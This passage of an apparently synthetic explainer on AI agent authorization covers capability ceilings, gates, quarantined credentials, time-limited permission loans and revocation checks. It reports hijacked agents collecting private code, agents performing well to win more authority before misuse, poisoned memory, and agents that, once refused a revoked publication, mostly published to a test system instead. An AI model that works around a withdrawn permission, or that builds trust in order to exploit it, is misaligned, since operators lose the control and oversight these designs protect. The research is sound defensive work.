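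The theorem doesn't cover information flow or whether a payment serves the clerk's request. It also gives no method for writing the list of permitted changes. For example, adding a software package and editing a configuration file may each be harmless alone but together open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang leave this problem open and have the gate recheck its estimate before each call.

### Is the theorem true by definition?

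Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, accept that the simplest kind of containment is "true by definition", because a gate that allows only calls within the ceiling cannot have allowed any outside it. They argue that a useful theorem compares a limit fixed at the start with an agent that keeps learning afterwards.

An agent's authority can grow even when the gate follows its own rules at every step. This happens in two designs. In one, the agent learns from experience which calls seem harmless and adds them to the list of permitted calls. In the other, the agent combines two permitted skills into a new one, which inherits their permissions even though nothing checks what the two skills do together.

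Their own design excludes both. What the agent learns may influence which calls it proposes, but it can't change the ceiling, the gate or the store of operator signatures. For a combined skill, the gate also considers effects that arise only from the combination, such as sending out a secret that another part of the skill has read. Only an update signed by the operator can widen the ceiling. Under these conditions, they prove that

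$$\Pr[\text{some effect exceeds the ceiling}] \le \delta_{\text{check}} + \delta_{\text{impl}} + \delta_{\text{hash}}.$$

The three terms are the probabilities that the check underestimates an effect, that something bypasses the gate, and that someone substitutes a different policy without detection. None of them depends on how wrong the agent's learned rules are.

This answers the objection, because the theorem rules out designs that someone might plausibly build. But the result depends on how reliable the check is, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no sound check for arbitrary shell commands and scripts. They tested four checks with 32 attempts to reach forbidden files, some of which used misleading labels or symbolic links. A check of names and stated intentions let 75% through, and one that resolved file paths in advance let 25% through. A check that monitored which file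 the program actually opened stopped all 32, but it covered only files opened within the same process. Other programs that the process started would need a separate monitor.

### Why a good record can't raise the ceiling

Suppose the assistant has paid 500 invoices without a mistake. This record is evidence that it reads invoices well, but not that it would resist a cleverly written injection. The assistant also produced much of the record itself. If the payment limit rose automatically with the number of correct payments, an attacker who controlled the assistant could let it pay invoices correctly until the limit was high enough, then use it to steal.

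In general, suppose good performance moves an agent through a series of growing ceilings,

$$B^{(1)} \subseteq B^{(2)} \subseteq \cdots \subseteq B^{(K)},$$

and the agent can produce the evidence for every step. Then the only guaranteed limit is $B^{(K)}$, even while the agent is still at $B^{(1)}$. Zhang and Zhang apply this to frameworks that gradually give agents more autonomy and eventually remove the last limit. Such a framework guarantees nothing against an agent that behaves well until then.

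Past performance can still help decide how much of a fixed $B$ is active. If that evidence is misleading, $P$ rises at most to $B$, a limit the user has already accepted. To guarantee a tighter limit, the grant has to require something the agent can't produce, such as an independent audit or a person's signature.

Active authority also tends to accumulate, because evidence from earlier in a session remains valid. The gate can counter this by withdrawing permissions that the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This lowers the expected damage from an error but doesn't improve the guarantee, because a hijacked agent can regain the permissions the same way it first got them.

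### New memories, tools and phases

If a grant lapsed after any change, the assistant would lose its authority whenever it saved a note about an invoice format. But if the grant lapsed only after a change to the list of tools, the assistant would keep its authority after changes that matter more.

Suppose a supplier claims by email that invoices from Keller need no confirmation, and the assistant saves this as a rule for later tasks. The model and tools have not changed, but text from an outsider now influences every payment the assistant proposes. Zhang and Zhang therefore distinguish content that informs a single answer from content that the agent stores and later acts on. They recommend tracking where stored content came from, restricting what the agent may store, and requiring review before actions with serious consequences.

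After the agent gains a new tool or skill, the gate must recompute what the agent can bring about, and may then need to reduce $P$ or request a new grant. An unchanged tool name is weak evidence that the tool still does the same thing, because it may now call a different remote service.

The task can also enter a new phase while the agent stays the same, as when a coding agent moves from testing to deployment. Its grant could include deployment under the ceiling but keep that permission inactive until a reviewer accepts the test results. Similarly, the invoice assistant could prepare a batch of payments without an active right to pay, and gain that right when the clerk confirms the batch. The clerk or reviewer needs to signal the new phase to the gate, because a hijacked agent could falsely report the change.

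A change to the gate itself, such as weaker approval rules, would undermine the proof. Such changes have to come through a channel outside the agent's authority.

### Accounts and keys that the agent acquires

Suppose the head of accounts lets the assistant register for free on suppliers' websites to download invoices. One website returns a key that can also place orders in the company's name. The policy permitted the call, nobody paid anything and the tool hasn't changed, but the assistant can now buy goods.

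Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, treat the use of a new resource as a separate decision from its acquisition. Their design has three stages after the provider delivers the resource:

1. **Quarantine.** The harness stores the key in a vault that the agent can't open.
2. **Resolution.** A separate component finds out what the key can do from the provider's authenticated records. If the records leave a relevant detail open, it assumes a proven worst case or stops.
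3. **Activation.** A monitor checks these powers, together with everything already active under the same authority, against the original grant. If they pass, the agent gets a reference that works only through a broker, and never sees the key.

The broker checks the grant again each time the agent uses the resource.

Zhu and Wang prove that payment and delivery records can't replace the second stage. Suppose two purchases have identical records, but one delivers a read-only key and the other an administrator key. A monitor with access only to the records has to treat both alike, so it either refuses the safe key or activates the dangerous one. Some cloud services already separate parts of this decision. On AWS, permission to start a virtual machine doesn't include permission to attach any particular role to it.

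The monitor considers all active resources together because limits on single resources miss some kinds of growth. An agent might register four free workers under four names when its grant allows one. Or it might hold one key that reads sensitive data and another that publishes, when the grant allows either but not both. Spending is a poor measure of authority too, because a refund restores the agent's budget but the key it bought may still work. The key therefore counts against the limit until the provider confirms its destruction or the system permanently blocks its use.

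In tests with prepared sequences of events, the reference design accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another 18 tests with Docker containers, both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized attempt to start a container. Zhu and Wang chose these cases to exercise their own rules, so the results show that the implementation follows the design, but they don't show how it would handle unfamiliar services. The design can't activate anything if the provider offers no reliable records or gives the agent the key without a gateway to control its use.

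### Authority on loan

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes lending authority to an agent for short periods and charging for it. The agent starts with a small baseline and may borrow more, up to a limit its owner sets, which corresponds to $B$. The organization sets a separate ceiling that forbids dangerous combinations within one session, such as the lethal trifecta. Access to sensitive data still counts after the agent returns the permission, because the model may retain what it read.

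Each borrowed permission $g$ has a weight $w_g$, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The agent pays per minute at the rate

$$\rho = s \sum_g h_g w_g.$$

The factor $s$ rises as the session comes closer to a forbidden combination, and $h_g$ rises if the agent has made many recent requests. Borrowing permissions draws down a budget that slowly refills. The issuer withdraws a borrowed permission when its loan expires, and withdraws all of them when the budget runs out.

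In the paper's example, a coding agent has to repair a failing build in a public repository. It borrows read access first, adds write access once it knows what to change, and returns both when it finishes. This uses 93 units of its budget, whereas borrowing both at the start for 20 minutes would use 240. In another example, an injected instruction makes the agent collect private code. Rising charges against its budget limit it to eight private repositories, and it holds access to each for 11 to 18 minutes. The ceiling on its authority, not the budget, stops it from publishing the code.

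These figures come from a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration. Nobody has yet shown that models would choose cheaper permissions when they see the prices. The provable part is a limit on borrowed authority over time. If the budget is $b$ at the start, refills at rate $r$, and the owner adds no extra credit, then over a period of length $T$

$$\int_0^T e(t)\,dt \le b + rT,$$

where $e(t)$ is the total weight of the borrowed permissions. With the example's maximum budget of 600 units and refill of 5 per minute, the limit is 900 units in an hour. Holding write access for one minute uses at least 3. This holds whatever the model does, apart from any delay in withdrawing permissions.

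Time limits suit some permissions better than others, because an agent can leak a file or pay a thief within seconds. The paper recommends separate approval for each use of a permission if its misuse can't be undone. The assistant could get temporary access to an archive of old invoices, but would need approval for each payment to a new supplier.

### Withdrawing an approval

Suppose the clerk approves Keller's payment and then hears that Keller has withdrawn the invoice. If the harness checked the approval earlier and doesn't recheck it, it will still make the payment.

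*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 advisories about security flaws in three agent products. All the flaws have since been fixed. In 12 of the advisories, the product did something that the approval didn't cover. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting the approved script.

The proposed remedy is to check authority in the same indivisible step that produces the effect. The check must find one complete approval that covers the exact action and is still valid. Suppose the clerk approves Keller's invoice, approves a corrected version that Keller sends later, and then withdraws the second approval. A gate might check separately whether any approval is still valid and whether any approval matches the current invoice. The first approval is still valid and the second matches the current invoice, so the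 gate would pay an invoice that nobody currently approves.

In a coding experiment, someone revoked an agent's permission to publish to a live system. A publishing service that checked only whether the files had changed still carried out all 12 revoked publications by agents based on GPT, Fable and Sonnet models. A service that rechecked the permission carried out none. In 11 of the 12 cases without prior notice, these agents responded to the refusal by publishing to a test system they had separate permission to use.

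Telling the model about a withdrawal helps, but less reliably. In other tasks, a timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized effects with those three models, but fewer with Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five models mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change.

An operator may also need to stop an agent altogether. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a kill switch that the gate checks before every action, so the agent can lose its authority before its credential expires. The paper reports no measurements of how well this works. Surapani and colleagues recommend separating the credential that identifies an agent from the credentials that let it act, and issuing those that let it act only for a specific call. An idle agent then has little authority to withdraw.

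### When growth is legitimate

Approving a call mid-task resembles Hydra's amplification, except that Hydra's templates fixed the new rights in advance and the rights ended with the call. A mid-task approval has neither limit unless the harness adds it, and the person approving may rely on an explanation the agent wrote.

Who may approve depends on whether the new authority lies under the ceiling. When purchasing confirms Keller's account number, the head of accounts has already agreed to such payments, so the employee who confirms the number doesn't need the right to pay anyone. Raising the ceiling requires more. If an approver adds a set of effects $D$, the new ceiling is

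$$B' = B \cup D, \qquad \text{and no-amplification requires } D \subseteq A_g,$$

where $A_g$ is the authority that the approver holds and may pass on. Otherwise a clerk with a limit of 1,000 euros could approve a payment of 3,000 and gain through the assistant what the company had withheld from her. The agent can't be the approver, because all its authority already lies in $B$. For the same reason, an agent can't approve another agent's request unless it has received the authority from someone else.

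The approver should also see facts the gate recorded, such as the exact account and amount, and not only the agent's description of them. In ToolFence, which Li and colleagues describe, a refused call can become a pending proposal with its exact arguments. A reviewer accepts or rejects the proposal, and after an approval the agent has to propose the call again. The gate then checks the call against the current stage of the task and the remaining budget. Since the reviewer may be another language model, a fixed ceiling should limit what it can approve.

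The approval should last no longer than the reason for it. A phone call about one invoice justifies one payment, so the gate should cancel the permission once the payment is made and let it expire if the payment never happens. Adding Keller to the supplier list is a separate decision for the head of accounts. The harness can report how often the gate has refused payments to Keller. Oswal and Cadeddu use similar records of refused actions to show operators what their policies lack. They keep one record per type of action so that an agent that retries many times can't flood the list. Frequent requests may show that the company needs to pay Keller regularly, but somebody still has to decide whether the assistant may do so without another phone call.
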